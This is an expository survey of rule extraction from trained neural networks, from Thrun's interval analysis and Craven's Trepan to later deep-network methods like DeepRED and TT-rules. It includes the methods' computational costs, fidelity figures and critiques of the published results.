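The method can still miss a valid rule. Take three inputs between 0 and 1 and three logistic hidden units with totals of 10(x − y), 10(y − z) and 10(z − x). The output unit is on when the hidden outputs add up to more than 2.05. The three totals always add up to zero, which keeps the sum of the hidden outputs below 2, so the output unit never turns on and "Always predict 0" is again valid. But the analysis narrows each hidden output only to between about 0.06 and 0.996 and then makes no further progress. Each hidden unit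 can reach 0.996 for some input, but separate ranges can't show that the three never do so together.

Thrun's test takes fairly little computation, even though rule checking has been proved co-NP-complete, because it may end without an answer. Each linear program takes polynomial time, and a user can limit the number of rounds. Thrun attributed the inconclusive results to analysing the layers separately. Optimising over several layers at once could confirm more rules, but he warned that efficient methods for doing so might accept rules that don't describe the network accurately.

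The test also needs candidate rules. Thrun usually started from a single case and widened its input ranges a little at a time, testing each wider rule. He also described starting from the rule "everything is in this class" and splitting the rules that fail, or taking candidates from a decision tree.

Thrun tried the method on a network that modelled a robot arm, looking for joint angles that would keep the arm from hitting its table. In one case the program removed eight of the ten bounds on the angles, and the resulting rule covered 17.1% of all configurations. Near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe positions, the rules became very narrow, and 10,000 of them still left about 16% of the space uncovered. Thrun wrote that networks "are their own best description" and doubted that accurate and compact rules would ever be possible for every network.

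### Growing a tree from the network's answers

*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. A learning program needs labelled examples, and a trained network can label any number of them. The paper's first algorithm still had to check whether every input in a region belongs to a class, which is the hard rule-checking problem again. Trepan, which followed, only queries the network on one complete input at a time, and each query takes a single pass through the network.

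Trepan builds its decision tree as follows:

1. It labels the training examples with the network's answers, even where those answers are wrong.
2. It picks the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at that leaf. A leaf with 40% of the cases and 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so it comes before one with 10% of the cases and 70% fidelity, which scores 0.03.
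3. If too few training examples reach the leaf, it generates more cases that satisfy all the tests above it and asks the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases for each test.
4. It finds the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N test by adding conditions one at a time.
5. It stops when the tree reaches the size set by the user, or when every leaf seems to contain only one class.

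The last check is statistical and can easily miss a rare exception. With the settings Craven and Shavlik used, the formula in Craven's thesis requires 52 cases in a row with the same label, which gives about 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases at the leaf have that label.

Generating cases for a path through the tree can be an NP-hard satisfiability problem if the path contains several M-of-N tests on the same features, because each case must pass all of them. Trepan avoids this by using each feature in at most one M-of-N test per path. This restriction also makes the trees easier to read, but it prevents Trepan from building some trees.

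The generated cases may also be unrealistic, because Trepan mostly draws each feature's value separately and so misses many of the connections between features. On a problem about faults in telephone lines, a version of Trepan without generated cases produced trees that matched the network better. Craven thought unrealistic cases were the most likely reason.

The cost of adding one test to the tree depends on the number of cases m, the number of features n and the largest number of values v that a feature can have. Craven derives it from the search for an M-of-N test:

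- A test can list up to nv conditions, so applying it to m cases takes about mnv steps.
- Each round of the search tries about mn changes, because there are n features and a numerical feature can have up to m cut-off points.
- The test can grow by one condition per round, so there can be up to nv rounds.

Multiplying the three gives

mnv × mn × nv = m²n³v².

Generating the cases takes fewer steps than this as long as the tree is no deeper than the number of features, so the total is O(m²n³v²) for each test. Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by eight, whereas it squares the number of subsets in a full search. For the promoter data, with 57 features of four values each and 1,000 cases, the bound is about 3 trillion steps. The actual number was far lower because the promoter tests averaged fewer than three conditions, while the bound allows for 228.

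This bound covers only a single test in the tree. Craven calls Trepan polynomial because the user fixes the size of the tree, so the number of tests counts as a constant. If the user required exact agreement with the network, the tree might have to be exponentially large. With tests on single features, an exact tree for parity over 21 inputs needs over two million tests. Trepan would finish quickly if limited to 15 tests, but its tree would leave at least six inputs untested on the path to each leaf, and so would agree with parity on exactly half of all input settings.

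### What learning theory adds

Craven used the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to try to determine how much more computation a user needs for a given increase in fidelity. In this framework, a learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a description that is wrong on at most a share ε of cases. An efficient learner does this in time polynomial in the number of features, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ. In rule extraction, a description is wrong when it disagrees with the network, so a PAC guarantee would be a guarantee of fidelity.

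Craven found no such guarantee for Trepan, and only partial ones for decision trees in general:

- Ehrenfeucht and Haussler gave an efficient learner for trees with yes/no features, but its running time is exponential in the tree's rank, a measure that depends on its depth and balance.
- Bshouty's algorithm can ask the network questions, as Trepan does, and handles any tree with yes/no features. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the smallest exact tree, which may be enormous, and its result is a logical circuit instead of a tree.
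- Kearns and Mansour showed that standard tree-growing programs can reach any accuracy if some available test always does slightly better than guessing. They did not show that the tree would stay small. Parity breaks the assumption for tests on single features, because no one input says anything about the answer.

All three results concern learning to arbitrarily high accuracy, but someone who wants a readable tree usually needs the best tree of a limited size. A variant called agnostic PAC learning fits this goal better, because the learner only has to come close to the best description of the permitted kind. Auer and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this for trees with d levels of tests. For n features and m cases, its running time is of the order of n^d × m^(d−1) × log m. With 57 features and 1,000 cases, going from two levels to four multiplies the running time by about 3 billion,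 so obtaining this guarantee is practical only for very shallow trees.

These guarantees also require cases drawn from the true distribution, whereas Trepan draws many of its cases from an estimate of that distribution. Craven left open the question of which assumptions would allow Trepan, or a modified version of it, to be an efficient learner. The polynomial bound therefore covers only running time, and users had to measure fidelity separately for each network.

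### Generality against speed

Craven noticed that, among the methods before Trepan, the ones that applied to the most kinds of network tended to scale worst. Thrun's interval analysis worked on any network whose units had continuous, monotonic activation functions, but it had no efficient search method. Alexander and Mozer's templates searched a huge space of rules quickly, but only for switch-like units and yes/no features.

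| Method | How the cost grows | What it requires | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MofN | Roughly as the cube of the connections per unit | Switch-like units with weights in a few groups | Exact agreement |
| Weight templates | As the square or cube of the inputs per unit | Switch-like units and yes/no features | Exact agreement, and rules that fit no template |
| Pruning first | Exponentially in the connections that remain | A network trained and pruned for the purpose | The original network |
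| Interval analysis | With the number of rules tested, which can be exponential | Continuous units that respond in one direction | Some valid general rules |
| Trepan | As m²n³v² for each test in the tree | Any classifier with a list of features as input | Guaranteed fidelity |

Craven was arguing for Trepan, so he had reason to stress the alternatives' weaknesses. But the pattern follows from how the fast methods save time. MofN doesn't have to compare every pair of similar connections because it assumes they are interchangeable, and the template method doesn't have to examine intermediate values because it assumes there are none. A method that works on any network can't assume such regularities and has to search for them.

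Trepan is both general and fast because it doesn't guarantee a match with the network. It doesn't need a neural network, and Craven applied it to groups of twenty networks whose outputs were combined by voting. Unless P = NP, every fast method that produces flat rules has to give up something similar.

Both general methods have drawbacks for an engineer who has to explain a network already in use. Interval analysis provides proofs, but it may take too long or leave much of the input space uncovered. Trepan provides a quick overview, but it may be wrong in the rare cases the engineer most needs to know about.

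## Experiments that measured the size of extracted rule sets

Craven wrote in 1996 that a fair amount of evidence showed that conjunctive-rule descriptions of networks are often very large and incomprehensible. He cited four works, the earliest by Saito and Nakano from 1988. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units, even though each rule could have at most four antecedents. If the other 22 output units needed as many, the whole network would need over 9,000 rules. Towell and Shavlik warned that the method might "drown researchers in a sea of rules".

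It is unclear how many rules that output needed, because the cap excluded longer rules and Saito and Nakano's weak validity test may have let some wrong rules through.

### SUBSET and MofN on two DNA problems

The most detailed figures for a subset algorithm come from Towell and Shavlik's 1993 comparison of SUBSET with their own MofN on two DNA problems. The first was recognising promoters, using 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The second was finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the DNA it discards. This problem used 1,000 sequences, each with one of two kinds of boundary or none at its centre.

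The experiments repeated tenfold cross-validation ten times on each problem. Each repetition split the examples into ten parts and trained ten networks, each on nine parts and tested on the remaining one. On average, SUBSET returned 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. MofN returned fewer rules than the biologists' original sets, which had 14 for promoters and 21 for splice junctions.

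The longer lists also matched the networks less well. Towell and Shavlik measured agreement on the training examples:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

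(The 99% must be slightly too high, since overall agreement can't exceed the larger of the two figures beside it.)

Neither method reproduced many of the networks' mistakes, so the rules are a poor guide to the networks' errors. Earlier tests, which Towell and Shavlik described in 1991, gave similar evidence. MofN's rules classified new cases better than the networks they came from, until a change in training reduced the networks' overfitting and made them as accurate as the rules.

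On new promoter cases, SUBSET's rules were about as accurate as those of C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees and rules directly from data. On splice junctions, SUBSET's 364 rules were much less accurate than C4.5's, so a user who read them all would have learned less than they could have from C4.5 without a network.

The counts of 322 and 364 partly reflect the limits that Towell and Shavlik set on SUBSET's search. The shorter promoter list they printed has 36 rules and is right on only 75% of cases, while always giving the same answer would be right on 50%. They label this test accuracy in the caption, but they extracted the list from a network trained on all 106 examples, and in the text they describe the same result as a 25% error rate on the training set. Accuracy on new sequences could well be lower.

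Towell and Shavlik wrote SUBSET only as a comparison for MofN, so another research group might have found better limits or a better way to choose which subsets to keep.

The count for MofN also favors the method, because Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before the algorithm's last step, which can split one weighted rule into as many as five. Five of the nine promoter rules they printed still contain numerical weights. One of them takes 4.0 times the number of matches in one group of nucleotides, adds 1.5 times the matches in a second group, subtracts 1.5 times the matches in a third, and compares the result with 10. A set of nine such rules is much shorter than a set of 322 conjunctive ones, but a biologist would have to do arithmetic to apply them.

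Besides producing long rule sets, SUBSET sometimes failed to extract a correct one. Four short conjunctive rules describe the first MONK's problem exactly. Towell and Shavlik built networks from deliberately damaged versions of those rules, then enlarged the training set to find when the network and the rules extracted by SUBSET and MofN each classified all 432 robots correctly. With one kind of damage, SUBSET's rules never did, although the network reliably learned the concept from half of the robots. MofN recovered the original rules from four of the five damaged versions and added a few useless antecedents in the fifth.

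### The size and fidelity of Trepan's trees

Craven tested Trepan on six classification problems:

- finding protein-coding regions in bacterial DNA (20,000 examples)
- diagnosing heart disease (303 patients)
- predicting word stress from spelling (5,438 examples)
- recognising promoters, with a larger and harder data set than Towell and Shavlik's (468 examples)
- diagnosing faults in telephone lines (2,686 examples)
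- telling the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes (435 members)

For the telephone problem, Trepan extracted trees from groups of twenty networks, each group with about 10,800 weights and threshold terms in total. For the other five problems, it extracted them from single networks with about 270 to 2,600 weights and threshold terms. Craven limited each tree to 31 tests and had Trepan use at least 10,000 cases to choose each test. All the figures below are for cases that neither the networks nor Trepan had seen.

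| Problem | Trepan's fidelity | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding regions | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% |
| Heart disease | 96.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% |
| Word stress | 91.0% | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% |
| Promoters | 89.1% | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% |
| Telephone faults | 89.3% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| House votes | 96.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% |

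Craven's summary of the same experiments gives 97.7% for House votes, so the top of the range is either 96.8% or 97.7%.

Some of this agreement would have occurred even if Trepan had never consulted a network. On coding regions, the network was wrong on 5.9% of cases and C4.5's tree on 9.6%, so both were right, and therefore agreed, on at least 84.5%. The same calculation gives at least 75.6% for promoters and 81.9% for House votes. Craven reports fidelity only for Trepan, so readers cannot tell from his figures how much higher it was than the fidelity of C4.5's tree.

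Craven measured the size of a tree by counting the conditions in all its tests, with an M-of-N test counting as N conditions. He compared Trepan with C4.5, whose tests have one condition each, and with ID2-of-3+, his improved version of a program that learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from data.

| Problem | Tests in Trepan's tree | Conditions, Trepan | Conditions, C4.5 | Conditions, ID2-of-3+ |
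|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding regions | 9.0 | 70.5 | 153.3 | 344.3 |
| Heart disease | 10.7 | 24.4 | 15.5 | 37.2 |
| Word stress | 26.2 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 258.0 |
| Promoters | 11.7 | 105.5 | 7.0 | 41.3 |
| Telephone faults | 9.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 475.5 |
| House votes | 11.5 | 29.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |

(For ID2-of-3+ on telephone faults, the thesis gives 109.9 conditions in one place and 475.5 in another. Only the second is possible, because the trees had 215 tests on average and every test has at least one condition.)

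Craven concluded that Trepan's trees were generally as comprehensible as trees learned directly from the data. This conclusion is fair for coding regions, where Trepan's tree was more accurate than C4.5's and less than half its size. It is hard to accept for promoters, where Trepan's tree had 15 times as many conditions as C4.5's, with about nine in each test, and its 2.4-percentage-point advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant. On word stress, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than Trepan, but its tree was much larger.

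Craven chose these problems because networks outperformed tree learners on them, and extraction makes most sense in such cases. The results therefore don't show how often an extracted tree would beat a directly learned one in general.

### Why larger trees helped only sometimes

Craven also recorded fidelity as Trepan added tests one at a time, up to 31. For word stress, fidelity kept rising as the tree grew, and Craven thought Trepan did worse than ID2-of-3+ largely because of the 31-test limit. He found a similar trade-off between fidelity and tree size for heart disease. For promoters and telephone faults, larger trees did not appreciably improve fidelity.

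Craven attributed the promoter result to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the sequence. A decision tree describes such a network poorly, much as conjunctive rules describe a majority vote poorly, because each test looks at only a few positions and the answer within each resulting group still depends on all the others. Trepan did worse here with a much larger tree limited to one condition per test than with a single M-of-N test. The form of the tests therefore mattered more than their number, and Craven suggested that a language other than decision trees might do better.

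Trepan's generated cases instead made the telephone trees worse, because the program used its extra tests on combinations that real telephone lines seldom produce. When Craven turned off the generated cases, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%.

When the training set was small, as in the heart-disease and promoter problems, trees grown without generated cases often matched the network less well as they got larger, because their later tests were based on only a few examples. For the coding-region problem, which had 20,000 examples, using generated cases made little difference.

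A third pattern appeared in a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Trepan extracted a tree that predicted only whether the network would forecast a rise or a fall. The tree's fidelity reached nearly 80% with the first test and then barely changed. Most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so they switched between a small rise and a small fall in many places, and a tree would need a separate branch for each switch.

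The chosen tree had 5 tests and 14 conditions, against 103 conditions for C4.5's tree. Despite its disagreements with the network, trading on its predictions over 216 days gave a profit curve close to the network's. The result was similar for a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with 4 tests and 14 conditions chose the same action as that network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic, and most of the disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. Fidelity counts disagreements over near-ties and clear-cut cases equally, so a tree that scores 80% may still describe the network well, or may describe it badly if the errors fall on the cases that matter.

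### Proven rules for a robot arm

Unlike Trepan's trees, the proven rules from Thrun's validity interval analysis may leave some inputs without an answer. The relevant measure of size is therefore the number of rules needed to cover the input space.

Thrun's network had only 13 units and learned from 8,192 examples how the joint angles of a robot arm determine its position. The program picked arm configurations at random. When no earlier rule covered a configuration, the program built a new rule around it that classified it as either "safe" or "unsafe".

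| Rules extracted | Share of all configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rules added between 14 and 23 percentage points of coverage. Thrun also wrote that 11 rules were enough, on average, to cover more than half the space, which doesn't fit these figures. The rules overlapped a great deal. The first ten covered an average of 9.8% each, which would total 98% without overlap, but together they covered only 30.2%. A method that chose its starting points more carefully might therefore have needed fewer rules.

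However, no such method could have covered the whole space with a finite number of rules, because each rule covers a box with straight sides, while the inputs are continuous and the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. The uncovered part is mostly near that boundary, where the tip of the arm is close to the table, and an arm that picks things up from the table might spend much of its time there.

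This is the clearest measurement from the period of how quickly a provably correct rule set can grow, and the network was very small. But the robot arm is a hard case for rules about single joint angles, since the height of the tip depends on several angles together. Thrun reported that the same method found compact descriptions for the MONK's problems, where short rules exist.

Craven also cited 1994 experiments in which he and Shavlik found that learning rules by querying the network was more efficient than conventional search. That result supports the move from search to queries that led to Trepan.

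### Rule sets that grow with the network

According to Craven, rule sets extracted unit by unit grow partly because trained networks often use many hidden units to represent a few underlying features.

For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, which is on when x1 and x2 are both true, and an output unit that is on when the hidden unit is. Two rules describe this network. Suppose the hidden unit is then replaced with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original weight on its connection to the output. If the original weight was 1 and the output unit has a threshold term of −0.5, the output unit now switches on when at least six of the ten copies are on. The copies are always on or off together, so the network computes the same function as before. But a method that writes conjunctive rules for each unit produces 10 rules for the hidden units and 210 for the output unit, one for each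 way of choosing six copies from ten. With M-of-N rules, the total is 11. A method that treats the network as a whole can still return the single rule "x1 and x2".

Simplifying the combined rules would also recover "x1 and x2" here, because the ten copies are identical. In a trained network, units that compute nearly the same function usually have slightly different weights, so their rules also differ slightly and are much harder to merge.

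Craven ran Trepan and his extended version of MofN on the same networks for word stress. MofN's rules contained 662 literals on average (another table in the thesis gives 616), while Trepan's trees had 72 conditions and slightly higher fidelity, 92.1% against 91.5%. On promoters, however, both methods' output had about 120 conditions.

This comparison varies the extraction method but not the network, so it doesn't test the claim directly. A direct test would train networks of several sizes on one task, confirm that they gave nearly the same answers, and count the rules extracted from each. Craven, Thrun, and Towell and Shavlik didn't do this, so their rule counts can't be used to tell how fast rule sets grow as networks get larger.

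### Size as a stand-in for readability

Craven used size to judge readability, citing psychological research that suggests people prefer simple concepts. Towell and Shavlik, who called comprehensibility "an ill-defined concept", cited studies of how people learn concepts and George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing. Researchers could test readability more directly by giving people rule sets of different lengths, asking them to predict the network's answers on new cases, and recording their errors and the time they took.

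Different counts can also favour different methods. SUBSET's lists were far longer than MofN's, but its individual rules were slightly shorter, with about five antecedents each for promoters and three for splice junctions, and fewer of those antecedents were negated. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that a single SUBSET rule was often easier to understand than a MofN rule, but they preferred MofN because its whole rule set was easier to follow. A long list of short rules could be the better choice for someone who wants an explanation of one decision, because that person may need to read only one rule.

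The number of conditions in an extracted model can depend on the format in which it is written. Craven converted Trepan's word-stress trees into lists of rules by writing one rule for each path from the top of a tree to a leaf. The lists gave the same answer as the trees on every case, but they had 337 conditions instead of 72 because the tests near the top of a tree were repeated in many rules.

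## Later attempts on larger networks and faster computers

The rule counts cited so far come from experiments on 1990s computers. By about 2015, computers were far faster, and deep learning had revived interest in explaining networks. If slow machines and a lack of interest had been the main obstacles, rule extraction should have started working on large networks after that. New systems are still appearing, including *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which explains deep networks with answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and *NeuroRule* (2026), which explains them by evolving sets of rules.

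Faster computers help little with a full search over subsets of connections, because each added input doubles the work. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more inputs in the same time, and one a million times faster can handle twenty more. Larger networks therefore needed better methods as well as faster computers.

### Extracting rules layer by layer

Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from TU Darmstadt, knew of no extraction algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on a deep network, meaning one with more than one hidden layer. Zilke's own algorithm, DeepRED, which also appeared as a paper in 2016, has four steps:

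1. Run the training examples through the network and record the output of every hidden unit.
2. Use C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. The tests in this tree are conditions such as "h2 is above 0.5".
3. For each of these conditions, grow another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. Continue in this way back to the inputs.
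4. Merge the layers by replacing each condition on a hidden unit with the rules for it, and delete contradictory and redundant results.

The last step can multiply the number of rules quickly. If a rule has three conditions, and the layer below has ten rules for each of them, merging can turn that one rule into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules. If the lower rules also have three conditions each, the merged rules have up to nine, and merging one more layer, again with ten rules per condition, can turn each of them into a billion.

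Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks, using a computing cluster that allowed each run 24 hours and about 10 GB of memory. Of 141 runs, 76 finished, 54 ran out of memory and 11 ran out of time. Every memory failure happened during merging.

The network with the most inputs had 784, one for each pixel of an image, and two hidden layers with 10 and 5 units. It distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits. Only 4 of the 21 runs on this network finished, all of them after Zilke had removed inputs the network could largely do without. In one of the failed runs, DeepRED extracted a set of 275,104 rules, but the program could not finish measuring their fidelity within the day.

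One of the successful runs returned a single condition with 87% fidelity, and another returned 120,426 conditions with 94% fidelity. Zilke trained C4.5 directly on the network's outputs, without using the hidden units, and reached about 94% fidelity with only eight conditions. An approximate description of this network could therefore be very short, and the enormous rule set resulted from the method. This fits Craven's earlier observation about unit-by-unit methods.

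Looking inside the network helped on two of the five problems. On one artificial data set, DeepRED returned four rules with 12 conditions in total and about 93% fidelity, while a comparable C4.5 result had 35 rules, 265 conditions and 92% fidelity. The other problem was parity over eight inputs. Zilke built this network by hand from small groups of units, each group computing the parity of two values. DeepRED recovered the function perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible inputs, whereas C4.5 never did better than chance. The perfect rule set had 128 rules with eight conditions each, the minimum for this function.

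### Networks that compute a known formula

In *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, González (2017) extended DeepRED and tested it on twenty networks whose correct description was known in advance. Nineteen had learned random logical formulas with 6 to 14 inputs, and one had learned parity over eight inputs. Each network had three hidden layers, with at most 45 hidden units in total, and gave the right answer for every possible input.

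Before extracting rules, González tried two ways of making the networks easier to describe. One was to remove connections and retrain, as long as accuracy fell by no more than 1%. This removed 86% to 98% of the connections in the networks for the random formulas. The other was to push the hidden units towards being fully on or fully off. When the program could use every possible input, it recovered almost all the formulas with at least 95% accuracy, even from networks that González had not altered. Removing connections made the rules for the hidden units much shorter.

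Parity was the exception. Six of the 30 runs that used every input were still merging rules when they reached the 24-hour limit, although a table of all 256 inputs and their answers would have described the function exactly. The best run that finished was right on 90% of inputs.

Zilke's hand-built parity network had been much easier to describe, because each of its hidden units depended on only a few values. In González's trained network, each unit in the first hidden layer could depend on all eight inputs. C4.5 had trouble predicting the state of such a unit, because it chooses one test at a time and no single input was informative enough. The errors were small in each layer but accumulated during merging. The rules for the first layer became exact only in runs where González had removed enough connections. How hard it was to extract rules therefore depended on how the network stored its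 function as well as on the function itself.

These two theses were student projects, so they don't show the best that a well-funded group could have done. Other researchers have since improved on DeepRED. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reports that a successor called REM-D saves time and memory by merging rules as soon as it produces them. A later method, ECLAIRE, aims to avoid a running time that grows exponentially with network depth and training set size. Both still approximate the units with decision trees or rules learned from examples, so neither guarantees an exact description.

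### Exact rules from specially designed networks

Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (2023), obtained exact rules by restricting the network. An ordinary hidden unit may have hundreds of inputs, too many to list every combination. Each building block in their networks has at most nine yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, so a table with at most 2^9 = 512 rows describes it completely. Their program, TT-rules, fills in the table and converts it into the shortest equivalent DNF. The final layer adds up the weights of the rules that fire and predicts the class if the total is above zero.

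At this stage the rules and the network give the same answer on every input. An optional step then merges rules that nearly always agree or nearly always disagree, which can slightly reduce accuracy.

The method worked on two collections of genetic data with 20,530 and 23,689 features, by far the largest inputs in any experiment described here, and produced 1,064 and 9,472 rules respectively. On three smaller data sets, extraction took between 7 and 70 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory. These results show that exact extraction can be fast if the designer keeps every unit small, but the method cannot explain an ordinary network that is already in use.

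The rules are also hard to use because no single rule decides the class. A person has to check all 9,472 and add up their weights. Rewriting them as rules that each decide the class alone could require exponentially many rules, as it does for the majority function.

The network also did not always improve the predictions. On census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the more accurate version of TT-rules had 288 rules and was right 85.1% of the time. A linear model that learned its rules directly from the data was right 85.2% of the time with 16 rules, although that method failed on the genetic data. On the data set with 23,689 features, TT-rules reached 83.5% accuracy and an ordinary linear model reached 83.3%.

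*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) takes a similar approach with a logic in which statements can be partly true. If every unit meets a certain condition, the extracted formula matches the network exactly. If some units do not, the method approximates them and measures how much the formula differs from the network. *NN2Rules* (2022) instead starts from a trained network and converts it into a rule list, in which the first rule that applies determines the output.

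### Learning rules by asking questions

Persia and Ozaki (2022), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, treated the network as a teacher. Their program looks for Horn rules, which have a list of conditions that must all be true and a single conclusion. It uses an algorithm that can provably identify any set of Horn rules in polynomial time if the teacher answers two kinds of question:

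- How do you classify this case?
- Do my rules match yours on every case, and if not, where do they differ?

A network can classify a single case in one pass, but checking a whole rule set against the network is the hard problem that extraction was supposed to avoid. Persia and Ozaki instead searched a random sample of cases for disagreements between the rules and the network. To cover every possible set of Horn rules over their 204 variables, a standard formula requires a sample of the order of 2^204 cases. They used about 71,000 divided by the error rate they would accept, which is practical but loses the formula's guarantee.

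The test network had 204 inputs and five hidden layers of 32, 16, 8, 16 and 32 units. The program stopped after at most 100 rounds of the second question, which took around 60 hours. Its rules differed from the network's outputs on 5.8% of test cases, and a typical rule had about 40 conditions. Growing a decision tree from the network's outputs took twice as long.

This was a favourable test for the method. Persia and Ozaki had generated the training labels with Horn rules they had built from the records of 165 liver cancer patients, so they knew that a good description in this format existed. That is not usually known for a network trained directly on patients' outcomes.

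### Compiling a network into a circuit

Other researchers compiled networks into logical forms that a program can query quickly, rather than into readable rules. One such form is the binary decision diagram, a decision tree that tests the inputs in a fixed order and stores identical subtrees only once. For parity over 21 inputs, the diagram contains only 41 tests, compared with more than a million conjunctive rules, because at each input it only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Majority over 51 inputs takes 676 tests. Once a program has the diagram, it can check any conjunctive rule in time proportional to the diagram's size.

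Building the diagram is the difficult part. In a majority vote, many paths lead to the same running total, so the diagram can merge them. If the weights are unequal, the totals may all differ, and few paths can merge. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) describes an earlier method by Chan and Darwiche that can produce a diagram with on the order of 2^(n/2) tests for one threshold unit with n inputs. That is about 1,000 tests for 20 inputs, 34 million for 50 and 10^15 for 100. The running time also includes a factor of n! because the method searches through the possible input orders.

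Compiling a whole network adds another difficulty. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) first compiles each neuron into a circuit that supports fast queries, then connects these circuits as the neurons are connected. The combined circuit may no longer support fast queries, so the program has to convert it one logic gate at a time, starting from the inputs. Each step takes polynomial time, but the result can still grow exponentially over many steps because joining two decision diagrams, for example, can produce one as large as the product of their sizes.

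*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* also states that three earlier methods, the most recent from 2019, could handle only small networks. It was written to propose an alternative, but the exponential bound supports its criticism of the Chan and Darwiche method.

### Explaining one decision with a solver

A solver can explain a single decision without producing a description of the whole network. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. The procedure starts with a rule that lists every feature of the case and tries to remove them one by one. Each time, the solver looks for values of the removed features that would change the network's answer. If none exist, the feature stays out, and otherwise it goes back into the rule.

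The three-clause network from the proof of hardness outputs 1 when x is false and y and z are true. Letting x vary never changes the output, so x drops out of the explanation. Letting y vary can change the output to 0, so y stays, and the same is true of z. After three questions, the explanation is "y and z".

An image with 784 pixels needs at most 784 questions. Each is co-NP-complete in the worst case, but solvers can settle many practical instances quickly. The result is always a prime implicant, but not necessarily the shortest one. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) connects such logical explanations with work on compiling classifiers and verifying networks.

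Explaining one decision also avoids printing an enormous rule set. In a majority vote among 51 inputs, the explanation of any one decision has only 26 conditions. Such an explanation is much less useful to an engineer who needs to know how the network will behave on all future cases.

### How large the networks became

| Year | Source | Largest network by number of inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
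| 2016 | Zilke | 784 inputs, 15 hidden units | 120,426 conditions at 94% fidelity |
| 2017 | González | 14 inputs, 45 hidden units | 26 of 30 runs finished when using every input |
| 2022 | Persia and Ozaki | 204 inputs, 104 hidden units | About 40 conditions per rule, 94% agreement |
| 2023 | Benamira and colleagues | 23,689 inputs, special design | 9,472 rules whose votes have to be added |

Apart from the specially designed ones, these networks are no larger than some from the 1990s. Zilke's digit network and the one that Persia and Ozaki used each had about 7,900 weights and threshold terms. In 1996, Craven extracted trees from groups of networks with about 10,800. Craven's method needed only the networks' answers, so the comparison reflects the choice of method more than the speed of the computer.

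In a 2023 review of 89 papers and 81 distinct methods, El Mekkaoui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Most of the methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Methods that search for rules or write them unit by unit involved complex operations even on shallow networks. The reviewers considered another group, methods that search for the inputs most typical of a class, unsuitable for deep networks. For deep networks, they recommended treating the network as a black box and fitting a simpler model to its outputs, as Trepan did in the 1990s.

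El Mekkaoui and colleagues warned that such a model only approximates the network and may represent it incompletely or inaccurately. They also wanted better ways to remove unnecessary rules, because extraction from large networks could leave too many.

Faster computers and renewed interest helped most where users accepted an approximation, an explanation of one decision or a specially designed network. They did not make it practical to describe an ordinary deep network with a short, exact set of rules. This is only moderately strong evidence that computational limits were the main obstacle, since few groups worked on the problem and some had small budgets. But programs did fail where the theory predicts, when merging layers, checking rules against every input or compiling whole networks.

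### Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Rules written unit by unit are easiest to understand if each hidden unit stands for something a person can name. Craven objected that networks often spread a concept over many units. El Mekkaoui and colleagues extended this objection to deep networks and suggested that the right intermediate terms might be patterns across groups of units.

Recent findings are more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

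If this holds for other networks, unit-by-unit rules become more useful, because a reader could name many of the intermediate conditions. In one of González's examples, two rules with eight literals in total describe the function exactly. In the unaltered network, the rules for the relevant units in the first hidden layer had 35 literals and included some complicated combinations of inputs. After González removed connections and pushed the units towards being fully on or off, the corresponding rules had only eight literals, and some of the units represented just "x5" or "x1 and x3".

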